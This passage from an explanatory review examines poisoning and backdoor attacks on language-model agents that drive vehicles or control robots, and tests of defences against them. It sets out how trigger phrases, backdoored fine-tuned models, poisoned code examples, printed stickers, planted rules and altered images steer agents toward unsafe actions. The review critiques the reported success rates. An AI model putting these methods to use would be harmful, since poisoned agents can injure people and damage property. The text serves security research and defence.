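The "Both" column is the product of the two before it. With GPT-3.5, the path deviated at a higher rate than this product, so some deviations must have had another cause. Perhaps only some of the retrieved records were poisoned, or the phrase itself influenced the model, or the agent planned badly.

One of the comparison attacks suggests that these other causes matter a good deal. Its phrase wasn't chosen to improve retrieval, and it filled the search results with poison in only 18.5% of cases, but the path still strayed too far in 37.8%. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the path strayed too far without an attack, so we can't subtract the agent's ordinary errors from the 56.8%.

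The pattern was reversed with Llama 3. The vehicle stopped suddenly in about three quarters of all cases, but its path strayed too far in fewer than 60%. Presumably, a sudden stop barely changes the path of a vehicle that was already moving slowly.

In their abstract, the researchers report an average attack success rate of over 80% on each of three agents, which drive, answer questions and manage medical records. That figure matches the average success rate for retrieval, while the average for the final outcome was 63%. It is wrong even for retrieval on the question-answering agent, where the rates were 58–67%.

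These success rates apply only when the phrase is in the query. That is a serious obstacle for an attacker targeting a vehicle, where software may write the query from what the sensors detect. Chen and colleagues' threat model doesn't include a way to get the phrase into a car's query. Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, assume that an attacker would have to break into the running system to do that.

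When Chen and colleagues reworded the trigger phrase but kept its meaning, the driving agent still retrieved the poisoned memories in 66.0% of cases. When they instead inserted three random letters, the rate was 46.9%. A passenger who said something similar to the phrase might therefore set off the attack by accident, although the researchers did not test this.

They did test two defences that act on the query. A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, and rephrasing uses a language model to reword the whole query. The final outcome occurred in 56.8% of driving cases without a defence, 47.2% with the filter and 50.0% with rephrasing. For the comparison attack described above, whose phrases are mostly gibberish, the filter reduced the rate from 37.8% to 4.6%, and rephrasing reduced it to 13.2%.

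Rephrasing worked much better for the medical-records agent, where it cut the outcome rate from 58.3% to 17.0%. That agent's trigger was only two tokens long and made the query far less probable under a language model. An attacker can evidently find a natural-sounding trigger more easily for some tasks than for others.

### Does a changed path mean a collision?

In *FuncPoison*, Long and Li (2025) reran AgentPoison on the same driving agent with GPT-3.5 and counted collisions. They used nuScenes, a collection of traffic scenes that test cars recorded in Boston and Singapore. A collision occurs when the planned path crosses another object. An attack succeeds if the plan leads to a collision or departs from the human driver's path by more than a set distance.

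| | Average deviation | Success with a 3-metre limit | Success with a 6-metre limit | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 1.46 m | 15.5% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| AgentPoison | 8.47 m | 80.6% | 50.6% | 3.56% |
| FuncPoison | 10.52 m | 86.3% | 82.3% | 4.58% |

AgentPoison increased collisions about 14-fold. But more than 95% of the cases counted as successes at the 3-metre limit involved no collision, and 15.5% of cases with no attack also counted as successes. Changing the limit alone shifts AgentPoison's success rate by 30 percentage points.

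The collision rate is uncertain too. In a recorded scene, the driver behind can't brake or swerve in response when the agent's vehicle stops. The rate can therefore include crashes that an alert driver would have avoided, and it leaves out any that another driver's panicked reaction would have caused.

Long and Li's own attack poisons a different store, the library of software tools that the agent can call. The agent chooses a tool by reading the tools' descriptions. When the researchers wrote a malicious tool's description in the format of a tool call, the agent picked that tool 98% of the time, compared with 18.3% for a tool with a normal description. The attacker needs to change the vehicle's tool library, but the query doesn't have to contain a particular phrase.

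*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentPoison on a driving task with newer models. The attacker aimed to make the agent control the vehicle unsafely, for example by stopping suddenly.

| Model | Tasks completed without attack | Attacker's behaviour occurred | Tasks completed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 51.5% | 39.0% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 63.8% | 48.8% | 60.4% |
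| Qwen3-Max (2025) | 44.5% | 82.9% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 39.5% | 92.7% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 57.5% | 95.2% | 48.0% |

Newer models aren't immune, and GPT-5-mini did no better than its predecessor. The large gap between Claude and GPT-5-mini also means we can't predict one model's resistance from another's.

The last two columns show that these rates do not measure danger. With GPT-5-mini, the attacker's behaviour occurred in 95.2% of runs and the agent completed its task in 48.0% of the same runs, so both happened in at least 43% of runs. Since the benchmark judges driving tasks by whether the agent kept to safety constraints, the attack often "succeeded" in drives that the benchmark judged safe.

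The agents also drove poorly without an attack, completing only 40–64% of their tasks. Feng and colleagues' software can carry out an attack by changing what the memory returns, so the results are better evidence of how a model responds to poison than of whether a search would find it. A model may not act on poison even when it is retrieved. In tests of conversational agents, *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that one memory system retrieved the poison every time, but GLM-5.3-Flash (2026) did what the attacker wanted in only 15% of later tasks.

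### A true record that activates a hidden fault

AgentPoison leaves the language model alone and needs a phrase in the query. Jiao and colleagues' attack, BALD-RAG, leaves the query alone but needs a corrupted model. It goes as follows:

1. The attacker fine-tunes a language model for driving or household tasks. Some of the training examples pair an unusual word with a dangerous decision.
2. The attacker publishes the model, and a developer adopts it because it performs well.
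3. The attacker plants an accurate record in the agent's store. It describes a specific situation and contains the unusual word.
4. The agent meets a similar situation and retrieves the record. The model reads the word and makes the dangerous decision.

The passage planted in the delivery robot's store could be the true rule about the freight lift with one odd word added as a trigger. A fact-checker would approve it, and an uncorrupted model could read it safely. In the retrieval tests, the trigger words changed the accuracy of uncorrupted fine-tuned models by at most about 4 percentage points.

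An attacker who controls the model could also train it to react to a situation directly, without a planted record, and Jiao and colleagues tested this too. But an attacker who uses the store can choose a new situation after the developer has installed the model, by planting another record.

The researchers tested the attack on GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, all from 2022 or 2023. In HighwayEnv, a simple motorway simulator, they tried to make the agent choose the wrong lane. They succeeded 100% of the time with GPT-3.5, 96.8% with Llama 2 and 95.2% with PaLM 2. In a test based on nuScenes, they tried to make the vehicle accelerate towards an obstacle and succeeded 35.5% of the time with each model.

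In the nuScenes tests, every model made the dangerous decision whenever the search returned a poisoned record, so the attack failed only when the search didn't return one. The HighwayEnv record described a very specific scene, with a particular model of red car ahead and its hazard lights on. The nuScenes record described a street with a grey rubbish bin. The bin is a small detail in a long description, so the other details probably decided which record matched best.

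A poisoned record about a rare scene is easy to retrieve, but the vehicle may never meet that scene unless the attacker stages it. Poisoning a record about a common scene gives the attacker many more chances to cause harm, although the system may retrieve other records of similar streets instead.

The 35.5% figure means the search returned a poisoned record in 11 of 31 test scenes. With so few scenes, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 55%. The three models' identical results don't make the figure more reliable, because all three used the same retriever and store.

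That store was also tiny, with three poisoned records and 25 genuine ones, so a random pick would have returned a poisoned record 11% of the time. In a store the size of Agent-Driver's, a record about a rubbish bin would have to outrank far more records, so the attack would probably succeed less often.

Jiao and colleagues tested a household robot in VirtualHome, a simulated home in which a language model writes a program for each task. They used BALD-RAG to try to make the robot put a knife on the bed, and the attack succeeded every time across ten tasks. The robot completed 40% of its proper tasks, the same as with an uncorrupted fine-tuned model.

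Genuine passages can protect an ordinary model by competing with the planted ones, as they did against Zou and colleagues' attack. Jiao and colleagues tested whether this works for a corrupted model by giving it one poisoned record together with several harmless ones. Two harmless records were enough for PaLM 2 to mostly make the right decision, but GPT-3.5 still made the attacker's decision almost every time with ten. A model trained to react to a word can do so regardless of the other evidence.

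Repairing the model was also difficult. The researchers tested repairs on a simpler version of the attack, with the unusual word in the query. Further training on clean examples reduced the attack's success rate in HighwayEnv from 100% to 58%. Training the model to ignore the word reduced the rate to zero, but a defender would have to know the word already.

### Examples that teach a robot to write faulty programs

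A language model can also control a robot by writing a program for each instruction. The developer gives the model a few example instructions with suitable programs, and the model follows their pattern. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) poisoned these examples.

The attack needs two triggers. If the user's instruction contains one of a group of common words, such as words for moving with care, the model adds a call to a function with a harmless name. The program works normally until the robot's camera sees a particular object, and then code hidden in the function takes over.

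The poisoned examples only teach the model to call the function. The attacker also has to install the function on the robot, which Liu and colleagues suggest could happen during a routine software update.

They optimised the examples with two language models. One rewrote the examples to produce more faulty programs, and the other improved the instructions for a judge meant to distinguish faulty programs from normal ones. After up to 20 rounds, the attack succeeded 90.5% of the time on a picture question-answering task, compared with 20.6% without this optimisation.

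In VirtualHome, the attack made a robot throw away a mobile phone in 82.5% of tests, and it made a simulated robot arm handle the wrong object in 83.3%. Both experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023.

The main tests put the examples directly into the model's context, without retrieval. But many systems retrieve their examples from a store, and Liu and colleagues tried this as a possible defence on the picture task, hoping the retriever would leave out the poisoned examples. However, 42% of the examples it retrieved were poisoned, and the attack still succeeded 87.6% of the time.

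The researchers then tested the attack on real machines, giving the model 12 examples, six of them poisoned. The first machine was a Jetbot, a small wheeled robot that drove at about 1 km/h on an indoor model road. It had to follow a lane, avoid the vehicle in front and park. It failed in 90–100% of runs with the trigger object in view and in 20–25% of runs without it, so the attack didn't cause all of the failures.

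The last test used a pre-release commercial self-driving vehicle in an enclosed area. A person told it to drive forward and stop behind a cardboard box, and GPT-3.5 Turbo turned the instruction into a program. The trigger object was a printed A4-sized picture. The vehicle hit the boxes in eight of ten runs with the picture in place, and stopped in time in all ten runs without it. In the two failed attacks, the camera had not recognised the picture.

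In three of the eight collisions, the vehicle's own protections triggered a warning and began braking, but only in the last half second.

Five Python developers examined 20 faulty programs and found nothing suspicious, because they couldn't see the function's code. When the researchers showed them all the code, they detected 65% of the faults and took about 15 minutes per program.

Checking the robot's behaviour worked better. On the Jetbot, software estimated the risk of an accident and stopped the robot when the risk exceeded a set level. This cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 25%, but also reduced the robot's normal performance by 10%. The researchers designed the software to prevent crashes, so it would not stop a robot from throwing away a phone.

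### What do these tests tell us about real vehicles and robots?

The three attacks assume very different kinds of access:

| What the attacker needs | AgentPoison | BALD-RAG | Contextual backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted material | 20 of about 23,000 records | 3 of 28 records in the nuScenes test | 6 of 12 examples in the vehicle test |
| Language model | Unchanged | Supplied by the attacker | Unchanged |
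| Software on the robot | Unchanged | Unchanged | Malicious function installed |
| User's instruction or query | Must contain the phrase | Any | Must contain a common word |
| Surroundings | Any | Must resemble the planted record | Must contain the trigger object |

None of these studies shows a real vehicle crashing because its agent retrieved a poisoned record. The vehicle that hit the boxes was running the attacker's code. An attacker who can install code on a vehicle has little need to poison its examples as well, except to control when the code runs and make the fault harder to trace.

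The vehicle test is still useful evidence about the last step of an attack, because it shows that a bad program from a language model can reach the motor and brakes of a full-sized vehicle, and that the vehicle's own safeguards may react too late. A poisoned memory that led a model to write such a program could have the same effect. The evidence does not yet include a test in which a poisoned memory leads an ordinary model to do this on a real vehicle without the help of a hidden function.

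The simulations are most informative about the agent's decisions. A language model reads the same kind of text whether it comes from a simulator or a real sensor, so a model that copies a planted action in simulation would probably copy it on the road. We know much less about what would happen next. A real vehicle would soon plan again, and the agent might recover if the trigger had gone. But Feng and colleagues warn that small errors can grow, because each bad decision changes the situation the agent faces next.

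Real memories may also be harder to poison. A driving agent that summarised its experiences before storing them might lose AgentPoison's phrase. Wang and colleagues designed MemPoison to overcome this problem. The attacker also needs access to the embedding model or a similar one. Chen and colleagues trained Agent-Driver's embedding models on public data, and a manufacturer could make this step harder by keeping its data private. However, their phrases often worked on other embedding models too.

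The simulations could underestimate the harm from repeated mistakes. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 500 papers, lists repeated unsafe behaviour as the main danger of a poisoned memory. The AgentPoison driving test covered only the next three seconds, which is too short to show whether a vehicle would make the same mistake every day until someone found the poisoned record. False maps and site rules could be even more dangerous because they may not need a trigger.

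The evidence for household robots is weaker than for vehicles. All of it comes from simulators, where the robots failed at most of their ordinary tasks. In Liu and colleagues' VirtualHome test, the robot fully completed only 18% of its tasks before the attack. A physical robot with the same abilities might fail to do what the attacker intended but still be dangerous, for example by dropping a knife on the way to the bedroom.

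## What happens when a robot's maps, rules or visual memories are poisoned?

A false map label or rule may need no trigger phrase, corrupted model or hidden code, because the robot consults it whenever an ordinary task requires it. In simulation, a printed sticker made a household robot fetch the wrong object. In another test, one planted rule reached the language model controlling a group of drones and ground robots for 17 of 20 commands. Researchers have also poisoned the visual memories of AI assistants, but not yet those of robots.

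### Which of these stores involve RAG?

Strictly speaking, RAG requires a language model that reads the search results, and only some of a robot's stores work this way. *A Semantic Autonomy Framework for VLM-Integrated Indoor Mobile Robots* (2026) warns against confusing a robot's lasting model of its surroundings with its searches of past observations or its history of events.

| Store | How the robot looks something up | What uses the result | Strict RAG? |
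| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written rules | Similarity between the command and each rule | A language model | Yes |
| Past images or video | Similarity between a query and each image or clip | A model that reads text and images | Yes |
| Map of embeddings | Similarity between a word and points on the map | Navigation software | No |
| Map of object labels | By label and position | A planning program | No |

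The agent in *HIMM* (2026) learns rules from its own mistakes, and software puts the rules most similar to the current question into the system prompt. The patrol robot in *ReSight* (2026) collected 648 images on one floor of an office building and 501 on another. A search of its memory returns three results by default, with their coordinates.

It is less clear whether maps count as RAG. *Training-Free Target-Aware Refinement of 3D Gaussian Language Map* (2026) concerns maps that turn a query word directly into a navigation goal. These maps are searched by embedding, but no language model writes an answer. *Embodied-RAG* (2024) stores images, positions and times in a map-like graph and adds a reasoning step to the search, so it counts as RAG.

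The distinction matters for defence because a filter that looks for suspicious text has nothing to inspect in a grid of object labels, and a language model that never reads the labels can't notice a contradiction. It matters less to the attacker, since a false entry in any of these stores can lead to a wrong action.

### How a sticker gets into a map

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, attacked a simulated household robot that has to find an object, pick it up and carry it to another place. The robot recognises objects with CLIP, a 2021 model that gives images and text comparable embeddings. It works as follows:

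1. A detector called DETIC draws a box around each object in view and works out its position.
2. CLIP compares the picture in each box with the name of the object the robot has to fetch.
3. If the best cosine similarity is above 0.28, the software labels that object as the goal. It writes the label into a 3D map made up of 5-centimetre cubes.
4. A planning program reads the map, sends the robot to the labelled position and tells it to pick up what is there.

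CLIP responds to printed words in a picture as well as to the appearance of objects. The researchers placed a sticker naming the goal object on a flat surface, closer to the robot's starting point than the real object. The attacker needs only a printer and a short visit to the house, with no access to the robot's software.

A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because the stickers scored in the same range as the real goal object, and a threshold high enough to exclude them would exclude it too. Without an attack, the goal object scored 0.28–0.30 and other objects scored 0.17–0.25.

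In several runs, the robot saw the sticker, explored for a few more seconds and then came back to pick it up. It relied on the label in the map and didn't check again before grasping. But the sticker was in view at that point, so CLIP might have made the same mistake again. We therefore can't tell how many of the errors depended on the map keeping the wrong label. Iranmanesh and Liu propose adding a label to the map only after several views, using software to flag objects with printed text, and having the robot look again before grasping. They didn't test these changes.

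### What does the 67.8% success rate mean?

The robot was not very capable even without an attack. Iranmanesh and Liu ran it on 1,199 test episodes and kept only those in which it at least carried the right object to its destination:

| Result without an attack | Episodes | Kept for the attack test | Wrong object picked up under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Didn't find the object | 860 | No | Not tested |
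| Found it but failed to pick it up | 159 | No | Not tested |
| Picked it up but didn't reach the destination | 121 | No | Not tested |
| Reached the destination but failed to put it down | 49 | Yes | 33 |
| Completed the task | 10 | Yes | 7 |

The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 episodes (67.8%). The robot had handled the same objects correctly before, which makes it easier to attribute the failures to the sticker. But the test covered only the 5% of episodes in which the robot worked best, so we can't apply the rate to the other 95%. The researchers stress that they didn't optimise the stickers' appearance or control the robot's viewing angle, but they chose positions that made the stickers easy to see.

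In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the robot picked up the sticker. This was easier than it would be in a real home, because the simulator attaches objects to the gripper without modelling contact. In the other three, the robot accidentally picked up a knife in front of the sticker, because CLIP had read the sticker in the background of the knife's picture. Bringing someone a knife instead of a cup is more dangerous than bringing them a sticker.

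The robot delivered the wrong object in only seven of the attacks. In the other 33, it carried the wrong object to the destination but failed to put it down, as had also happened with the right object.

The researchers also had to make the robot vulnerable before they could attack it. The original system, HomeRobot, identifies objects with DETIC alone, and they say that printed text doesn't fool DETIC, so they added CLIP and let it overrule DETIC. They justify this by noting that other robots use CLIP or similar models, and they separately fooled EmbCLIP, an existing navigation agent. They also cite a benchmark in which handwritten labels reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26 percentage points on average. The HomeRobot experiment is good evidence of what happens once a robot misreads a label, but it does not show that the released version has this weakness.

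### One rule for every command

A planted rule can reach the language model even if the attacker doesn't know what the operator will ask. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated military site where a robot, three drones and two ground vehicles guard five gates. The knowledge base contains 60 rules, 20 each on workflow, engagement and the units' capabilities. For each command, the software retrieves the three most similar rules, and Llama 3.2, a 2024 model, decides what each unit should do.

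The attacker can add rules to the store and knows the embedding model, but can't see the commands. The planted rule therefore targets the average embedding of the commands an operator is likely to give:

ē = (1/|Q|) Σ φ(q)

where Q is a set of likely commands and φ(q) is the embedding of command q. All the embeddings have length 1, so the dot product of a rule's embedding with ē equals the rule's average similarity to the commands.

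Suppose there are three likely commands, with embeddings at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, and the third-best genuine rule scores 0.80 for each:

| Planted rule | Command at 0° | Command at 30° | Command at 60° | Retrieved for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At 0°, aimed at one command | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.500 | 2 of 3 commands |
| At 30°, aimed at the average | 0.866 | 1.000 | 0.866 | All 3 commands |

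Unlike AgentPoison, which uses a phrase to move queries towards the planted records, this attack places the record close to the ordinary queries. This works because the commands resemble each other, and nearly all mention gates, drones, vehicles or the robot. It would work much less well on an encyclopedia, whose readers ask about unrelated subjects. A delivery robot is closer to the military case, since most requests mention parcels, floors and rooms.

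Solanki and colleagues filled the planted rules with words common to many kinds of command. The rules directed all units to a single gate, which would leave the other gates unguarded. The researchers tested the rules on 20 commands but don't describe using a separate set to choose the words, so their attacker may have known more about what the operator would say than a real attacker would.

One planted rule was among the three retrieved for 17 of the 20 commands. With five planted rules, an average of 2.65 of the three retrieved rules were false, and planting more made no difference.

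The margins were small. For an order to secure all the gates, the planted rule scored 0.844 and the best genuine rule 0.832. When the operator reported an unknown vehicle at the west gate, two genuine rules scored 0.852 and 0.839, and the planted rule came third at 0.831.

### Did the planted rule change what the robots did?

The researchers write that a single rule can corrupt mission decisions, but they counted a mission as a failure if any planted rule was in the model's context, whatever the model decided. They don't report how often Llama 3.2 sent the units to the attacker's gate. In the unknown-vehicle example, the model also received a genuine rule to start identifying the vehicle, and it may have followed that one.

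A better test would record the model's decisions and the robots' actions separately. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, in a simulated kitchen and recorded which harmful actions the model attempted and which ones the simulator carried out. They put the false text directly into the robots' instructions or observations, so they didn't test retrieval.

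They also found that text aimed at one robot could affect the others, because a single model call chose actions for all of them. Giving each robot its own call reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In the military system, Llama 3.2 likewise decides for all six units, so if it followed the planted rule, every gate but one could lose its guards at once.

### Can a detector find the planted rule?

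Solanki and colleagues also built a detector called CLD-KB. It retrieves ten candidate rules instead of three, tests them in order and gives the language model the first three that pass. It permanently deletes any rule that fails.

CLD-KB runs two tests, and a rule has to pass both. One is a one-class support vector machine, a standard method that learns a boundary around normal examples and rejects anything outside it. Here the normal examples are the embeddings of the 60 genuine rules.

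The other test, called category spread, measures how clearly a rule belongs to one of the three categories. It first finds the distance from rule r to the nearest rule in each category c:

d(r, c) = min over e in c of (1 − cos(r, e))

spread(r) = largest d(r, c) − smallest d(r, c)

A genuine rule should lie close to its own category and far from at least one other, so its spread should be large. A planted rule that mixes words from all three categories should lie about equally far from each. CLD-KB rejects rules with a spread below 0.17.

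The detector rejected all 24 planted rules and none of the 60 genuine ones, and it added about 7 milliseconds per mission. Two standard methods each found 13 of the planted rules, and two others found none.

But the 60 genuine rules in the test were the same ones that CLD-KB had learned from. As written, the formula compares each of them with every rule in its own category, including itself, at a distance of zero. This makes the spread of a known rule larger than that of an equally good new one. The distances below are invented to illustrate the problem:

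| Rule | Nearest workflow rule | Nearest engagement rule | Nearest capability rule | Spread | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine workflow rule, already in the reference set | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | Kept |
| The same rule, if it were new | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.14 | Deleted |
| Planted rule | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.05 | Deleted |

The researchers didn't test CLD-KB on any new genuine rules, so we don't know how many it would delete. They also chose the threshold of 0.17 after seeing that the planted rules scored below 0.15 and the genuine ones above 0.20.

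Used alone, the support vector machine detected all 24 planted rules but wrongly rejected one genuine rule. A second test can't restore a rule that the first has rejected, so CLD-KB's perfect score must depend on a different setting for the support vector machine.

### What if there are no fixed categories or clean copy?

Without fixed categories, CLD-KB could not measure category spread and would have to rely on the support vector machine. Even with categories, a genuine rule might span several. For example, a building's rule on what robots should do in the freight lift during a fire could cover procedure, permission and equipment. An attacker could also plant a rule that fits into one category. Solanki and colleagues expect the support vector machine to catch such a rule, but leave such attacks to future work.

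A clean reference copy is even more important because CLD-KB learns what is normal when the system starts up, so it would treat any rule planted before then as normal. This is a particular problem for an agent like the one in *HIMM*, which gets its rules from its own experience and may never have had an approved set to copy.

If a clean copy of the rules exists, the software can reject any rule that isn't in it. The paper's evaluation identified planted rules this way. A statistical detector is useful mainly when people keep adding genuine rules, a case the evaluation did not cover.

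Deleting a record can also do harm. *StateWise* (2026) reports a test of 150 cases in which the researchers changed only one memory record. An incorrect record made agents much worse at their tasks and led to unsafe actions. Removing it helped only modestly. On one measure, agents scored 80.7% with the correct record and 45.3% with no record. CLD-KB's main measure in the mission tests would miss this harm, because it checks that no planted rule is present but not that the model received the rule it needed.

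### Pictures that a model misremembers

An attacker can poison a visual memory without adding any text. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, 2026) studies assistants that store the pictures users share and retrieve them in later conversations. Its attack, LUCID, makes small changes to a picture's pixels so that a model misidentifies what it shows. For example, an assistant might wrongly remember a meal as free of an allergen.

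The attacker has to alter the picture before it reaches the assistant, perhaps by compromising the service that hosts it or software between the camera and the assistant. The attacker can't change any text, read the memory or inspect the assistant's models. The user doesn't need to say a trigger phrase.

To make picture x resemble a target picture x* with caption c*, LUCID looks for a change δ that maximises

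L_image(x + δ, x*) + λ · L_text(x + δ, c*)

The first term rewards a match with the target picture's features, and the second rewards a match with its caption. No colour value may change by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The software makes 1,000 small adjustments using three public versions of CLIP. The attacker relies on the altered picture fooling other models too.

Bouzidi and colleagues tested two situations. In what they call poisoning, the conversation already describes the picture, so the text may contradict the false image. In injection, the false image belongs to a new topic, so no earlier text contradicts it. They report average attack success rates of 61.6% for poisoning and 58.4% for injection across five memory systems using GPT-4o (2024).

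The poisoning rate needs care, because it counts answers that resemble the target picture, not wrong answers:

| Memory system | Altered picture retrieved | Poisoning success | Success divided by retrieval | Drop in correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuRAG | 91.7% | 81.5% | 0.89 | 16.7% |
| UniversalRAG | 89.2% | 79.3% | 0.89 | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 69.5% | 61.8% | 0.89 | 16.7% |
| AUGUSTUS | 54.4% | 48.3% | 0.89 | 17.5% |
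| NGMemory | 41.9% | 37.2% | 0.89 | 17.5% |

The success rate is the same fraction of the retrieval rate in all five systems. With the real target picture instead of an altered one, the two rates were identical. The success rate therefore seems to reflect whether the picture was retrieved much more than how the model used it. The drop in correct answers is a better measure of harm, and it was much smaller. The model could often still find the answer in the text of the conversation.

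The injection rate is more meaningful because it counts an attack only if the false claim appeared in the assistant's reply. It ranged from 37.5% with Mem0 to 81.3% with NGMemory. These rates are all multiples of one sixteenth, so each system may have been tested on as few as 16 questions. Newer models were not clearly safer. With UniversalRAG, the attack succeeded 56.3% of the time against both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025), 62.5% against Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and 81.3% against GPT-4.1 (2025).

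Blurring each picture before the model described it cut the injection rate from 36% to 16% with GPT-4o-mini. The memory systems still retrieved the altered pictures at least 87.5% of the time, so the benefit came from more accurate descriptions. Asking a language model to review the descriptions had no effect, because a false description can be plausible. The researchers warn that stronger attacks may still work on blurred pictures.

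*MemVenom* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) assumes a more powerful attacker, who can add linked text and images to the memory of a web-browsing agent. The agent retrieves them when a visual trigger appears on a page. The attack succeeded up to 99.15% of the time against agents running GPT-5 models. The researchers call it black-box, but their formula for choosing the trigger uses the retriever's image encoder and the embeddings of memories already in the store.

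Neither attack has been tried on a robot. A robot fills its memory from its own camera, so a LUCID attacker would need to intercept the camera feed or make a physical pattern that works from different angles and in different light. A printed sign would be easier. One test question in *ReSight* requires an image in which the sign for room 805 is legible. A false sign with that number could enter the memory the same way as the real one, although the study did not include an attack.

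### How little has been tested?

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects 58 records of attacks on embodied agents up to 15 August 2026. Each record could count under several headings. Only two directly covered context and memory, which includes retrieved documents, while four covered the robot's internal picture of the world and 29 covered cameras and other sensors.

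Even those two offer little evidence about long-term memory. The contextual backdoor that made a test vehicle hit cardboard boxes used poisoned example programs, and CrossInject hides instructions in the text and images that an agent receives.

The count leaves out some relevant work because the survey classifies each attack mainly by what the attacker corrupts first. It lists BALD under the model supply chain, user instructions and the robot's picture of the world, although one version of BALD plants records in a store. The household sticker would likewise count mainly as an attack on the robot's surroundings, even though the robot acts on the map. A broader definition would raise the total, but probably not by much.

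Liu, Guo and colleagues also caution that the number of papers on a subject reflects researchers' attention rather than the level of risk. Sensor attacks may be popular partly because they are easy to measure. Research on defences is similarly uneven. Of 61 defences, 46 cover the interface that turns decisions into actions and only two cover context and memory.

In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found no reusable benchmark that tests the long-term effects of poisoned memories on embodied agents. They recommend that researchers keep testing after an attack ends and report how long detection and recovery take.

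### Why does persistence matter more for a robot?

A persistent error gives a small risk many chances to cause harm. Suppose a false map entry leads to an accident on 1% of trips, independently each time. The chance of at least one accident in n trips is

P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

This probability is 1% for one trip but 63% for 100 trips. A delivery robot that makes 20 trips a day would reach 63% in five days, and the attacker could have left long before then.

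A robot may act on an error before anyone has seen it, whereas a chatbot's user may notice an error in the answer and ask again before acting on it. Some of a robot's actions also can't be undone. In one of Nagaraja and colleagues' tests, the attacker tries to make a robot break a mug it needs for its task. If the attack works, the robot can't complete the task even if it returns to its proper instructions.

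A robot may also store the result of an attack as ordinary experience, as the delivery robot did with its trips by the loading dock. Liu, Chen and colleagues warn that a robot could learn from such experience that it can drive through a restricted area.

Errors can persist in a robot's memory even without an attacker. In *NavHarness* (2026), a robot writes notes about a house for use in later tasks. The notes raised its success rate from 72.8% to 80.5%, so switching off the memory would make it fail more often. But in one later session, the robot followed an incomplete note to the wrong mirror. An attacker could exploit the same reliance on notes.

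How easily someone can correct an error depends partly on what the robot keeps. The warehouse system built by Yammine and colleagues keeps its video clips and describes one only when a question requires it, so a better model could later describe the same clip correctly. The household robot's map keeps the label but not the picture it came from, so the robot would have to go back and look at the object again.

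## Can poisoned passages be caught by their content or outvoted?

Content checks can detect a planted passage if it reads like gibberish, closely resembles other planted passages or contradicts what the model learned in training. A single fluent falsehood about one particular building shows none of these signs. Genuine passages can still outvote it, but only if the search returns enough of them that answer the same question.

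### Three ways to inspect a passage

Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a language model. For a passage of T tokens, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A filter that discards passages above a set perplexity should catch the strings of odd words that some attackers optimise against an embedding model, but miss a falsehood that a language model has written in ordinary prose.

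It should also miss most true passages with a trigger word added, because the formula averages over the whole passage. Suppose a 100-token passage has a perplexity of 20. Replacing one token with a word that has a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity only to about 22.

Clustering looks for passages that are too alike. K-means, a standard method, sorts passages into groups so as to minimise

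Σ ‖E(p_i) − μ_i‖²

where E(p_i) is a passage's embedding and μ_i is the average embedding of its group. A filter can then discard a suspiciously tight group. Unlike CLD-KB, the detector for a robot team's rules, this check needs no clean reference copy. It should catch an attacker who plants five versions of one story, but a single planted passage has nothing to cluster with. Genuine passages that agree with each other can also form a tight group.

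A language model can also compare passages with what it learned in training. TrustRAG, a defence from 2025, combines this check with clustering. It runs K-means on the retrieved passages, discards the suspicious ones, and tells the model to answer from the remaining passages and its own knowledge.

| Poison | Perplexity | Clustering | Model's own knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimised gibberish | Should catch it | Only if there are several | No help unless it states a known falsehood |
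| Five similar, fluent falsehoods | Should miss them | Should catch them | Catches them if the model knows the truth |
| One fluent falsehood about a famous person | Should miss it | Should miss it | Should catch it |
| One fluent falsehood about a private building | Should miss it | Should miss it | Should miss it |
| A true passage with a trigger word | Should usually miss it | Should miss it | Should miss it |

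### Answering from one passage at a time

A system can limit how much influence each passage has instead of judging the passages. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) presents RobustRAG, which gives the language model one retrieved passage at a time and asks it to answer the question or reply "I don't know". It then leaves out the passages that don't help and combines the answers from the rest. One version compares the keywords in the answers. Another builds the final answer word by word, checking whether the most probable word leads the second most probable by a set margin.

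Suppose the delivery robot has to choose between the freight lift and the attacker's route through the loading dock. It retrieves five passages, and each one that mentions a route gets one vote:

| Poisoned passages | If every genuine passage gives the route | If only one genuine passage gives the route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | Lift wins 4–1 | 1–1 tie |
| 2 of 5 | Lift wins 3–2 | Dock wins 2–1 |
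| 3 of 5 | Dock wins 3–2 | Dock wins 3–1 |

For a given question, RobustRAG calculates a guaranteed minimum quality for the answer when k′ of the k retrieved passages are corrupted. This minimum holds whatever the corrupted passages contain.

The reasoning is easiest to see with a simple vote. An attacker who replaces k′ passages can take at most k′ votes from the right answer and give k′ to a rival. The right answer is therefore certain to win if

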